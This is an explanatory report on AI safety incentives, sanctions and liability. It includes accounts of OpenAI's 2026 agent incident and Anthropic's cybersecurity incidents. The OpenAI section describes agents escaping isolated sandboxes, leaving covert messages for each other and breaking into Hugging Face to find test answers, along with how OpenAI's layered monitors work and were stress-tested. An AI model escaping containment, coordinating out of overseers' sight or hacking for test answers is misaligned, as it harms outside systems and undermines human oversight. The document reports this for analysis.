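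The team lasted less than a year. OpenAI broke it up after its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024. Fortune (2024), citing unnamed sources, reported that the company had declined the team's requests for computing power. It reported that Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals and that others, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. The team did publish an experiment in which a weaker model controlled a stronger one, but a source said the lack of computing power prevented its more ambitious work. Leike wrote publicly that the team had been "sailing against the wind".

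The public learned of the refusals only because people left OpenAI and talked about them. Until then, nobody outside the company could see how much computing power the team was getting, so the promise brought OpenAI good publicity at first but put little pressure on it to deliver. The later bad publicity did not lead OpenAI to restore the team.

The wording would have made the promise hard to check even with good data. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of computing power in July 2023 and ten times as much three years later. The promise covered 20 percent of what it had "secured to date", so it would amount to 20 units, or 2 percent of the later total. If OpenAI meant to spread those units over four years, it would be five a year. A company growing this fast can keep a promise based on its current size while the share of its resources devoted to safety shrinks.

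### What is known about staff and spending

Figures for safety staff are rare and seldom measure the same thing. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) in August that about 30 people there had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most things people can), and that about 16 remained. This is one former employee's estimate, and it leaves out people who work on ordinary misuse or security. Anthropic doubled its safeguards staff before releasing Fable 5, but the size of that increase is unclear without the starting number.

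Estimates of a firm's investment in AI safety can vary enormously depending on how safety is defined. Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate in January 2024 that Meta had around 40,000 people working on "safety and security". Most of that effort concerns what people post on its social networks, so the number is of almost no use in judging the safety of Meta's AI models. Alphabet and Meta publish their total spending on research and development, as listed companies must, but do not separate AI safety from the rest.

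In August 2026, OpenAI estimated in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its new monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it monitors. The company said it would not bill customers for this, according to Constantin's *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (2026). In September, its chief research officer, Mark Chen, told MIT Technology Review that the company had moved between 5 and 10 percent of its computing power from training to safety work, including monitoring, according to a *Media Monitor* summary (2026).

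The first figure may account for much of the second. If OpenAI monitored activity that used a quarter of its computing power, and monitoring added 20 percent to that quarter, the addition would be 5 percent of the total, the bottom of Chen's range. In that case the move would have provided computing power for monitoring models but very little for research on making them behave better. Both are safety capacity, but the superalignment team was meant to do the research. Still, 5 percent of a much larger company's computing power could easily exceed the whole 2023 promise, as in the example above, where it would be 50 units against 20.

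### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

OpenAI moved those resources after the best-documented failure of internal controls at any AI developer, which the company describes in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). In May 2026, OpenAI was training experimental models by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. Many of the models were supposed to work alone in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers without internet access.

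On 12 May an agent left a note for other agents in Artifactory, a system that OpenAI's sandboxes used to install software. By 26 May an agent had used Artifactory to reach the internet. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed Artifactory. By 8 July the security team had closed one way in and rebuilt the system, which also wiped the agents' messages. OpenAI then resumed its tests of hacking ability, and that same day the agents found a new way out and set up another message board. Within a week they had broken into Hugging Face, looking for answers to the test.

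OpenAI had people who could find the problem, but no reliable way to get their findings to someone who would stop the work. In late May, one internal team saw an agent using the message board and also saw forbidden internet access, but the leaders who handled the July crash did not understand that the agents were communicating. *Media Monitor* also relays a New York Times report that employees had warned executives months earlier that the company was not monitoring its models properly during training.

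OpenAI already used monitors to read its models' written reasoning during many training runs and most internal coding work, but not during these tests. It had also deliberately removed some protections to measure the most its models could do. In later trials, giving the model the instructions and software that surround it in ChatGPT cut its tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. The safeguards were strongest where customers would notice a failure, as we would expect if OpenAI had spent money on safety to avoid lawsuits and bad publicity, though the purpose of the test explains part of the difference.

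Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI says its own alert on 19 July led it to the agents, and that it then notified Hugging Face. This conflicts with the account given in connection with California's suit, in which OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face. OpenAI made its role public on 21 July.

### What OpenAI changed, and when

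The table sets the main official inquiries and other pressures beside the changes OpenAI announced. All dates are in 2026.

| Date | Pressure | Change at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 19–21 July | Hugging Face has just published the intrusion | Stops the tests, locks away the main model involved, and halts research runs in which models could execute code or reach the internet |
| By 29 July | | Brings in outside advisers and briefs the board's safety committee |
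| August | Fifteen attorneys general tell it to keep its records; California opens a formal investigation | |
| 18 August | | Reports a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release; keeps its largest planned run on hold; requires monitoring of more work |
| 26 August | | Publishes a technical report and new rules for responding to alerts |
| Late September | Australia says OpenAI took 84 days to report a breach of its national health-care system | Pauses training for 11 days after another escape; publishes draft guidelines for documenting the safety of training |
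| 29 September | California serves a subpoena | |
| 29 October | | Describes its expanded monitoring |
| 16 November | California sues | Announces that four outside groups will assess its safeguards from inside the company |
| 18 November | | Says monitoring covers most uses of its models |

The European AI Office and Alabama's attorney general also made inquiries. But OpenAI made its first changes before any of the official inquiries in the table, so those inquiries cannot have caused them. These changes, which OpenAI (2026) listed in its July announcement, included strict controls that it said would slow its research.

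The August pause had a second cause. On 7 August, internal tests suggested that a coming model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's own safety framework. The company told reporters that the new measures were not simply a reaction to the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It had an obvious reason to say so, but the dates partly support the claim. OpenAI extended monitoring to all of Astra's tool use only after the 7 August result. It had also restricted another model before the scandal. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published the day before the company disclosed its role, describes how it paused internal access to a model built for long tasks, added monitoring, and then restored limited access.

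### The October account of monitoring

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) gives the fullest description of the new controls. The system works in stages so that the company doesn't have to examine everything closely. Detectors that need little compute check patterns in a model's internal activity as it runs. If they find something suspicious, another model reviews the conversation and the tools the agent used. AI investigators then search transcripts and system records, and the most serious alerts go to human reviewers. Under the rules OpenAI announced in August, reviewers are expected to stop the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

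That last rule may be the most valuable change on the list. The monitor triggers a deadline, and doubt is a reason to stop, whereas a monitor that only writes reports is easy to ignore when a launch is near. How well the rule works still depends on whether the people on duty feel free to stop an expensive run.

It is harder to tell how far coverage has grown, because OpenAI has described it differently each time.

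| When | What OpenAI said it monitored |
|---|---|
| Before the intrusion | Many of the most advanced training runs and most internal coding agents |
| August | All reinforcement learning and tests with tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol; all of Astra's work with tools |
| October | All reinforcement learning and tests for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra; all internal use of its coding tool, Codex; most work by models more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking |
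| November | Most internal and external uses, including all internal uses with tools |

The October statement drops the condition about tools, but its firmest guarantee covers only stronger models, so readers cannot tell whether a test of a Sol-level model was more or less likely to be monitored in October than in August. The November wording, from EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), is simpler and seems broader.

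OpenAI also tested the system on a simulation of the July intrusion. The system would have raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face, according to webindia123's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* (2026). This is weak evidence, because OpenAI had used what it learned from the intrusion to improve the monitors.

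A real escape in September was a better test. A model got onto the internet from an environment meant to be isolated. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. In the earlier case, almost two months passed between the first forbidden internet access and the alert that led to an investigation. OpenAI had become much better at noticing escapes, but its new sandboxes had still failed to keep the model in.

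*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a three-week outside stress test of the system as it stood in July, carried out by one employee each from the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research. In November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as the first outside groups to work inside the company. OpenAI announced this on the day California sued, but negotiating with four organisations takes more than a day, so the filing itself can't have prompted the arrangements.

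Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that OpenAI also fired members of its safety team who had been involved in the Hugging Face investigation. Three former employees published a letter responding to allegations about their firings, and OpenAI answered with an internal memo and a public statement. Whatever the reasons, the firings could make remaining staff more careful about what they report, which would weaken the controls that failed in May.

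### Anthropic's incidents and its delay

Anthropic made its first disclosure on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's. By 9 September it had described four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic explained that it had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged the models' behaviour misaligned, rather than blaming the misconfiguration alone, because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly.

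The timing suggests that one developer's exposure can make another check its own systems, much as OSHA's press releases led neighbouring factories to improve. Or Anthropic may already have known about the incidents and decided it was now safer to publish them. Either way, disclosure did not at first lead to a slowdown. Constantin reported in August that Anthropic saw no need for one.

Anthropic had changed its mind by 30 November, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that it had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. It had also paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in its own research on making AI more capable. Amodei said that no incident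 had prompted the delay.

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in December that Anthropic's six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues during the delay, which probably explains much of the difference. But the estimate measures how much the delay slows AI, while the delay's purpose was to gain time for safety work. It could be very useful if it lets the security team finish something before training begins that it would otherwise have finished afterward.

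The pause on releases is probably the more expensive step. It resembles a regulator refusing a licence, except that Anthropic itself decides when the filters are good enough, and a company losing sales every day will be tempted to approve them too early.

### Safety, reputation or regulation

The simplest reading is that both companies found their models more dangerous than they had thought and spent more to control them. In the worked example, a developer that raises its estimate of the risk raises its safety budget even if the penalties stay the same. Sam Altman gave this sort of explanation when he told the journalist Alex Heath that OpenAI's unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", quoted by the newsletter thezvi. This reading also fits OpenAI's spending, much of which went on internal tests that no customer sees.

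Concern for reputation explains other details better. OpenAI published many posts about its improvements, while Australia says it waited 84 days to hear about its own breach. The delay may be innocent, because OpenAI was still going through records of agent activity back to January. Chen said OpenAI would not let itself fall far behind the frontier. A company mainly worried about its image would slow down while people were watching, but not long enough to lose its lead.

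The companies may also have taken these steps to prepare for rules they expect. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that structured safety documents should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, and offers early guidelines for them. A company that already has such documents could comply with little extra work, just as Anthropic would benefit from the binding laws it has asked for. This motive is not necessarily bad for safety, but it favours controls that a regulator can inspect.

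All three motives could influence the same company, and they are hard to tell apart from the public record. The closest thing to a comparison is how OpenAI responded before and after the problem became public. After the crash in early July, when only people inside the company knew about the problem, OpenAI rebuilt the system and resumed testing within days. After the problem became public, it halted work for weeks. But in early July its leaders did not yet understand what the agents had been doing, so better information, rather than exposure, could explain the stronger response.

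Some evidence would help show why developers invest in safety. If the main motive was reputation, the share of computing power spent on safety should fall once reporters lose interest. OpenAI could help test this by reporting its share again in a year, using the same definition. If the motive was safety, developers should respond just as strongly to incidents that never become public. If it was regulation, spending should follow the text of draft laws and drop when a bill fails. Counts of how often a monitor stopped a valuable run, and how often a manager overruled the monitor, would be better evidence than any budget.

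Outsiders cannot collect most of this from public information. Brundage and colleagues point out that published material rarely shows whether a company softened or withheld bad results, and that developers can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use private data. They want auditors to have access to governance records, the allocation of computing power and interviews with staff. OpenAI's new assessors could gather evidence of that kind if their agreements let them request it and publish their findings.

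## How sanctions change training and controls at firms that use AI

A hospital or law firm that buys access to an AI model usually cannot retrain it, and knows little about how the developer tested it. The firm can therefore make its use of the model safer by choosing a supplier, training staff, checking the model's output and deciding where people may use it.

UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites findings that AI legal research tools hallucinated (produced plausible but false output) at rates of 17 to 33 percent. Choosing the best of those tools over the worst would roughly halve the errors, but someone would still have to catch the rest. Firms also need to enforce limits on AI use. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer at the US Justice Department who broke department policy by uploading confidential documents to a public AI platform.

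### Who should pay when AI output causes harm

When either the developer or the user can prevent an error, the liability rule affects which of them has a reason to try. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) models an AI firm that can spend money to make its output more accurate and an expert, such as a doctor or lawyer, who can pay to check it.

The expert chooses between a safe course, which gains nothing and harms nobody, and a risky one, which pays the expert but may injure a client. The AI system recommends one of them. Its accuracy is the probability that its recommendation is based on sound information. Sound recommendations are always right, and unsound ones are no better than a coin toss. Checking exposes some unsound recommendations. The expert knows how good the technology is in general but cannot observe how much this developer has spent on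 improving it.

If the expert has to pay for harm, he checks whenever checking is worthwhile for society, because he bears all the consequences. But the developer then spends nothing on accuracy, because it pays no damages and can't charge more for an improvement that buyers can't see. If the developer has to pay, it invests in accuracy, but the expert has less reason to check and more reason to take risks.

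The paper illustrates this with an example in which the risky course earns the expert 4 and has a 30 percent chance of being harmful if he takes it without advice. The harm to the client is 20, and the expert also loses 4 in reputation, whoever pays the damages. Checking costs 0.2 and catches 80 percent of unsound recommendations. The table shows the results at three levels of starting accuracy. The joint gain is what the developer and expert earn together after paying for all harm.

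| Starting accuracy | Who pays for harm | Does the expert check? | Final accuracy | Chance of harm | Joint gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Expert | Yes | 50% | 1.5% | 1.12 |
| 50% | Developer | No | 63% | 5.5% | 0.99 |
| 80% | Expert | Yes | 80% | 0.6% | 2.04 |
| 80% | Developer | No | 89% | 1.6% | 2.19 |
| 90% | Expert | No | 90% | 1.5% | 2.36 |
| 90% | Developer | No | 98% | 0.3% | 2.60 |

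The joint gain is higher with the expert liable until starting accuracy reaches about 65 percent, and higher with the developer liable after that. De Chiara and colleagues conclude that the best rule may change as AI improves. However, the rule with the higher joint gain is not always the safer one. At 80 percent starting accuracy, developer liability gives the higher joint gain even though clients are harmed more than twice as often as under expert liability. This is because the expert saves the cost of checking and no longer rejects unsound recommendations that happened to be right. Someone who cared only about preventing harm would keep the expert liable until starting accuracy reached about 89 percent, when the expert stops checking even if liable.

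When the expert is liable, a more accurate model can lead to more harm. As the model's starting accuracy goes from 80 to 90 percent, the chance of harm rises from 0.6 to 1.5 percent, because the expert now trusts the model enough to stop checking it. Better checking can also make the model worse, by weakening the developer's incentive to improve it. Suppose the developer is liable but the expert still checks to protect his reputation. If he catches 80 percent of unsound recommendations, the developer gains only a fifth as much from making its model more accurate as it would if he caught none.

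De Chiara and colleagues also consider letting the expert escape liability by proving that he checked. This produces more checking than is worthwhile, and some of it may be symbolic. If a court can verify that he checked but not what he found, an expert with little reputation at stake may check only to pass liability to the developer, then follow the recommendation even after finding it unsound.

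### How deployers' losses reach the developer

In this model, the developer spends nothing when the expert is liable, but only because buyers can't see how much it invests. De Chiara and colleagues find that if buyers could see this, making the expert liable would produce the right amount of both checking and accuracy, because the developer could charge more for a better product.

In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) studies a market where buyers can see how safe an AI model is. One developer invests in safety, then bargains over the model's fee with each of several competing deployers. When accidents happen, the deployers lose reputation or pay penalties. In Tsoy's example, the deployers are travel agencies whose chatbot might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. A safer model reduces these losses, so the deployers will pay more for it.

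Unlike most small firms, Tsoy's deployers can also train the model further on their own data. Accidents cost a deployer

b / (k + n^ρ)^β

for each unit it sells, where n is the amount of safety data the developer has used and k is the amount the deployer adds. The exponent ρ is below 1 because the developer's general data suit the deployer's work less well than its own data do. β measures how quickly more data reduce accidents, and b is larger when accidents are more expensive. The deployer adds data until the total in the brackets reaches a target,

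(β·b·A / λ)^(1/(1+β))

where λ is the price of data and A is how much profit the deployer loses when its costs rise. Heavier sanctions on deployers raise b. If β is 1, doubling b raises the target by about 41 percent.

If the developer supplies more safety while deployers are still below their target, the deployers cut their own spending to match and total safety stays the same. Total safety rises only once the developer provides more than the deployers would have bought for themselves. A developer with many customers may well do so, because one round of safety training serves them all.

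Competing deployers spend more on safety than they would if they set the level together. A deployer that reduces its accidents has lower costs and also takes sales from its rivals, but the industry as a whole gains nothing from sales that change hands. With five deployers, moderately similar products (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1) and β equal to 1, the target is about 53 percent higher than the one that would maximise the industry's profits. But competition also reduces profits, and each extra rival lowers the target somewhat.

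The developer, by contrast, may invest too little because it receives only part of the benefit. If it charges a flat subscription and has the same bargaining power as its customers, it gets half of what they save and pays the whole cost. Tsoy suggests that minimum standards or subsidies could raise its investment, but strict standards might drive it out of the market.

Tsoy also finds that dividing existing liability differently between the developer and deployers changes only the fees. A developer that pays more of the damages charges its customers more, and everyone invests as before. This contradicts De Chiara and colleagues, who find that the division matters a great deal. The results differ because firms in Tsoy's model can observe and bargain over each other's safety work. A large bank may be able to test a model and negotiate a contract based on the results, but a small law firm with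 a standard subscription cannot. Independent tests that publish error rates would bring the small firm closer to the bank's position.

Tsoy's model makes several other assumptions that favour the market. Accidents decline predictably as firms add safety data, deployers are all alike, and no deployer gains enough of an advantage from AI to drive out the rest. The model also excludes catastrophic risks. Most importantly for sanctions, deployers demand safety only to the extent that accidents cost them. If the people they harm never find out that AI was involved, b is small and deployers have little reason to buy safety from the developer.

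### Penalties for invented citations

Courts have punished lawyers for filing AI hallucinations more often than any authority has punished other users of AI. The typical offence, citing a case that does not exist, is unusually easy to detect because the opposing lawyer has a strong incentive to look the case up.

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about AI-fabricated material. It held 712 decisions at the end of December 2025, about 90 percent of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 12 October 2026 it held 2,184, including 1,492 from the United States, according to Vaquill, a company that sells legal data. Most of the American entries concern people who represented themselves. Vaquill counted 4 entries involving American lawyers in 2023, 14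 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

Penalties are usually modest. Only 158 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers record a payment, and the median payment is $3,000, including awards of the other side's legal fees. The largest was $110,204, in Oregon. Warnings are also common. In Canada, a lawyer had to pay $31,150 in costs to the regulator of Ontario's lawyers. An expert told Law Times that this was the highest figure from any Canadian court or tribunal. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a New York judge ended a case because of false citations and then ordered the lawyer responsible to pay nearly $39,000.

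If checking the citations in a brief takes two hours of a lawyer's time at $300 an hour, the check costs $600. A $3,000 penalty alone justifies that expense only if an unchecked brief has at least a 20 percent chance of incurring it. For many briefs the chance is probably lower. But lawyers may also lose clients, and some lose the right to appear in court. In June 2026, a federal appeals court in California fined two lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months.

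Some orders directly require training or new controls. Charlotin lists a California case in which a lawyer had to pay $1,001 and take four hours of live classes. In a Georgia case on the same list, the state's highest court barred a prosecutor from appearing before it for six months and required 12 hours of classes. In May 2026 a federal judge in Maine struck out a brief and required procedures and a certification from the firm. Classes may improve the habits of the lawyer who takes them, but a procedure can also catch colleagues' mistakes.

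Professional bodies and courts have also written rules for lawyers who have not been sanctioned. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) says that law firm managers must set clear policies on AI, and that how much a lawyer must check depends on the tool and the task. One state has since amended its court rules to require filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist. Other courts have seen no need for a special rule. The federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi considered requiring lawyers to certify their use of AI but decided against it.

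There is less evidence about how firms responded. Langham (2026), writing for the Maryland bar association, describes a lawyer who told a federal judge that he and his firm had taken concrete steps to avoid relying too much on AI. The lawyer was awaiting the judge's decision, so he had an incentive to say this, and his statement does not show how well the steps worked.

The penalties don't seem to have reduced the number of cases so far either. Social Science Space's *A status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026) calls the growth in 2025 an explosion. The penalties may still have worked, because lawyers were using AI more and judges were looking harder for its mistakes. Nobody knows the actual error rate, because the database only includes false citations that a court noticed.

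### The firm that trained its lawyers

A Delaware dispute, *Leiske v. Kidd*, shows how a firm can benefit from training even when it fails to prevent an error. Richard Rollo, a lawyer at Richards, Layton & Finger, used an AI tool to condense a brief and left a junior lawyer and a paralegal to check the citations. The other side told the court that the brief contained invented quotations. Rollo filed a correction the next day, but he only removed the quotation marks and left the false descriptions of the cases in place.

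According to Brinsa, Rollo chaired the firm's AI subcommittee and was leading its trial of the tool. The firm's policy required an experienced lawyer to review AI output, and more than 200 employees had completed its training on AI ethics before he filed the brief. The judge, Lori Will, decided that these safeguards were exceptional circumstances that relieved the firm of joint responsibility. She ordered Rollo to pay $2,500 himself but did not require him to take a class, because he already taught the subject to his colleagues.

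The ruling gives other firms a financial reason to train their staff, much as a negligence rule does. It also lets a firm avoid the penalty by having a control that nobody followed. The policy might have worked if the firm's filing system had blocked each brief until a lawyer confirmed opening every case it cited. The training may still have prevented mistakes by other lawyers at the firm, which no judge would have seen.

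### New York City's hiring-algorithm law

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use an automated tool to screen applicants to have an independent auditor test it every year. The audit compares how often the tool favours people of each sex and racial group. The employer must post a summary of the results and tell applicants that it uses the tool. An employer that fails to do so can be penalised even if the tool has made no error, but the law does not require employers to stop using a tool that performs badly.

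Few employers have posted the bias audits and notices that New York City's Local Law 144 requires for some automated hiring tools. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audits and 13 notices. The other employers were not necessarily breaking the law, which covers only tools that replace human judgment or substantially assist it, as the city's rules narrowly define this. An employer can decide that its managers have enough say in hiring for the law not to apply. Outsiders cannot see how the managers use the tool, so they can't tell an exempt employer from one that is ignoring the law.

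The fine may be large enough, but the city detects few violations. The fine is at most $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for each later one, and every day of use without an audit counts separately, so a year could cost nearly $550,000. An audit by the New York State Comptroller in December 2025 found that the city's enforcement agency relied mainly on complaints and had received only two. Applicants rarely know that software rejected them, so they are unlikely to complain. The agency had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies.

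An employer that posts a bad result gives rejected applicants evidence for a discrimination suit, so it may reasonably prefer to withhold the result and accept a small chance of a fine.

### The AI literacy duty

Article 4 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, required developers and deployers to do what they could to ensure that their staff had "a sufficient level of AI literacy" for the systems they used. The level required depends on the employees' knowledge and on the people the system affects. A recruiter who uses AI to rank applicants would therefore need different training from a programmer who uses it to write code.

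The duty took effect in February 2025, but national authorities had no power to enforce it until August 2026. The Act sets no specific fine for breaching the duty and leaves penalties to national law. The European Commission has said that firms don't need certificates and can keep their own records of training. In November 2025, the Commission proposed removing the duty from firms and having governments encourage training instead. A firm planning its training budget at that point had reason to wait.

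Many employees had no training in AI shortly before the duty began. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues surveyed about 48,000 people in 47 countries around the end of 2024 for *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025). Among employees, 47 percent said they had received some training in AI, and 40 percent said their workplace had a policy on generative AI. About two-thirds of those who used AI at work had relied on its output without checking it. These answers predate the duty, so they cannot show whether it helped. A later rise in training would not show this either, because firms also train people to get more work out of AI. Surveys may count a course on writing better prompts as training even if it doesn't teach people to spot false answers.

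### Punishing the professional or the firm

A lawyer who may have to pay a penalty personally has a strong reason to check a brief. Courts often try to identify the person at fault. ip fray reports that the judge in a Kansas patent case imposed $12,000 in fines, including $5,000 against the lawyer who had used ChatGPT without verifying its output. A federal magistrate in Delaware found that three lawyers had broken professional rules but fined only two, sparing a local lawyer who had received the brief at the last minute and accepted responsibility for it (Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*).

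But the person who pays is only one of the differences between these sanctions.

| | Invented citations | New York City's hiring law | AI literacy duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who usually pays | The lawyer | The employer | The firm |
| Trigger | A false statement in a court filing | A missing audit or notice | Too little training |
| Who can detect it | The opponent or the judge | An applicant, who seldom knows, or the city | An authority that asks |
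| Is the requirement clear? | Yes | Only once the employer accepts that the law covers it | Not very |

New York employers might have complied more often if their competitors could detect violations as easily as a lawyer can look up a case. Naming a hiring manager in the law would not have made violations easier to detect. The difference in results is therefore weak evidence about whether it is better to punish people or firms.

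Personal penalties probably do more than penalties on firms to make professionals check their own work, but they produce training less reliably. The firm pays for courses, decides how much time staff have for checking and can prevent a filing that nobody has reviewed. A junior lawyer who fears a fine cannot do most of this. Joint responsibility gives the firm a reason to act, especially if it can avoid a penalty only by showing that its controls worked in practice. The distinction between personal and firm penalties matters less for many of the lawyers in these cases. Stanford CIS found that most worked alone or in small firms, and a personal penalty on a lawyer who practises alone is also a penalty on the firm.

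Court filings are a good way to test how sanctions affect firms' training and controls, because researchers can check whether the cited cases exist. They could use difference-in-differences to compare the change in the share of briefs with false citations in courts that began holding firms jointly responsible with the change in courts that punish only the lawyer. They would still have to ask firms what training they gave and whether they gave it before or after the courts began holding firms responsible.

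## When looking for problems increases the penalty

A law firm that searched its old court filings for invented citations would learn where its checks had failed. It would also have a list of false statements it had made to judges, which a client or regulator could use against it. *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*, by the legal scholar Jennifer Arlen (1994), analyses this problem, in which monitoring prevents some wrongdoing but also produces the evidence used to punish the firm for the rest.

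Suppose a firm's employees commit an average of 0.10 violations a year, or one every ten years, and the authorities learn of 20 percent of them. If the firm monitors its employees, violations fall by half, but the authorities learn of 80 percent of those that remain.

| | Violations a year | Chance of detection | Expected sanction, as a share of the full fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitoring | 0.10 | 20% | 0.020 |
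| Monitoring | 0.05 | 80% | 0.040 |
| Monitoring and reporting, with the fine cut by 60% | 0.05 | 80% | 0.016 |

Monitoring doubles the firm's expected fines even though it halves the violations. The increase grows with the size of the fine, from $200,000 a year if the fine is $10 million to $2 million a year if it is $100 million. Becker's cheap method of deterrence, with few inspections and heavy fines, can therefore discourage a firm from looking for its own violations.

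A 60 percent reduction in the fine for firms that monitor and report what they find can make monitoring profitable again. If the full fine is $100 million, monitoring saves the firm $400,000 a year, so the firm will not spend more than that on it.

### Rewarding firms that look

The problem affects only some safety measures. In *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, Arlen and Kraakman (1997) distinguish measures that make wrongdoing harder from measures that make punishment more likely. A warehouse lock prevents theft without producing evidence against the firm, so ordinary strict liability gives the firm a good reason to buy one. A securities firm that records its brokers' calls deters some fraud, but it also creates evidence that prosecutors can demand.

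Arlen and Kraakman propose a high default penalty and a much lower one for firms that monitor, investigate and report. The lower penalty should still make the firm pay for the harm that still occurs. If a violation does $10 million of harm and the authorities learn of 80 percent of violations, the reduced fine should be $12.5 million, so that the firm pays an average of $10 million per violation.

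The standard penalty then has to be high enough to make monitoring worthwhile. If monitoring costs $300,000 a year, a firm that monitors expects to pay $800,000 a year, including $500,000 in fines. A firm that doesn't monitor pays a fine only once in fifty years on average, so the standard fine has to exceed $40 million. At $40 million, the reduction for monitoring is about 69 percent.

A firm also needs a reason to report a violation once it has found one. If reporting reduces the fine by 60 percent, a firm that reports is certain to pay the remaining 40 percent, while a firm that stays silent pays the full fine only if someone else reveals the violation. A firm that cares only about money will stay silent if it thinks the chance of that is below 40 percent.

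### Compliance credit in American law

American courts have used a version of this remedy since 1991, when federal sentencing guidelines for organisations took effect. A judge multiplies a base fine by a factor that depends on the firm's score. A firm starts with five points, which means a fine of one to two times the base. An effective compliance programme removes three points and so cuts the fine by 60 percent, unless the firm unreasonably delayed reporting the crime. Prompt reporting, cooperation and acceptance of responsibility remove another five, which can reduce the fine to a twentieth of the base.

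Arlen and Kraakman thought the original guidelines needed major changes. The fine did not depend on how likely the authorities were to discover the crime, so it could be far too small for crimes that are easy to hide. A firm also automatically lost its credit for monitoring if senior officials had taken part in the crime, however good the monitoring was. The Sentencing Commission relaxed that rule in 2010.

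Prosecutors apply similar tests when they decide whether to charge a company. Under Justice Department guidance, they consider whether its compliance programme is well designed, has enough resources and authority, and works in practice. Since 2024 the guidance has also covered how companies manage the risks of AI. Under the department's Criminal Division policy, revised in May 2025, a company that reports voluntarily, cooperates fully and repairs the fault normally escapes prosecution, although it must give up its profits from the crime. A company that cooperates but did not report voluntarily can have its fine reduced by at most half.

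Critics object that this rewards programmes that exist only on paper. *Organizational Misconduct* observes that courts and agencies typically judge a firm's care by whether it had internal compliance structures. A firm may then buy the cheapest structure that will satisfy them. The Delaware law firm in *Leiske v. Kidd* escaped joint responsibility partly because it had a review policy, although its lawyers had not followed it properly.

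The evidence on whether compliance programmes work is mixed. McKendall, DeMarr and Jones-Rikkers (2002) found that ethics and compliance programmes at large companies did not reduce workplace safety violations. Toffel and Short (2011) found that American facilities that reported their own environmental violations and promised to police themselves later improved. Some may have intended to improve anyway. Still, reporting a violation is probably a better sign of a working programme than a written policy, because the firm has something to lose by reporting.

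Judges rarely give the credit. Of the 4,946 organisations American courts sentenced between 1992 and 2021, only 11 received a reduction for an effective programme, according to the Sentencing Commission. Most had no programme. These figures are weak evidence about large companies, which often settle with prosecutors before any judge calculates a score.

### What breached firms left unwritten

The best evidence that fear of liability changes what firms record comes from cybersecurity. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) draws on 69 interviews with lawyers, investigators, insurers and regulators. After a breach, American firms often let an outside lawyer run the response. The lawyer hires the technical investigators, hoping a court will treat their findings as privileged, so that opponents in a lawsuit cannot demand them.

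None of the 23 lawyers in the study always encouraged investigators to write a final report, and about half normally told them not to. One investigator estimated that lawyers requested a formal report in less than 5 percent of cases. Another spent two or three days arguing with lawyers who did not want a report to call a server vulnerable. Some lawyers also kept recommendations out of reports. If a client carried out three of nine recommendations and then had another breach, the report would prove that the client had ignored the other six.

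Investigators thought these habits harmed later security. A firm that received its advice by phone could not check a year later whether it had followed the advice, and new staff might never hear it. Some advice, such as a list of 7,000 internet addresses to block, is impractical to give aloud. IT managers also had no document to show senior managers when asking for money.

Lawyers often excluded the employees who knew the systems best from wider discussions of the breach. Lawyers were also least likely to allow a report when a firm's security had been very poor, so firms had the least documentation of the failures they most needed to understand. Insurers received too little information to learn which precautions worked, which makes it harder to charge careful clients less.

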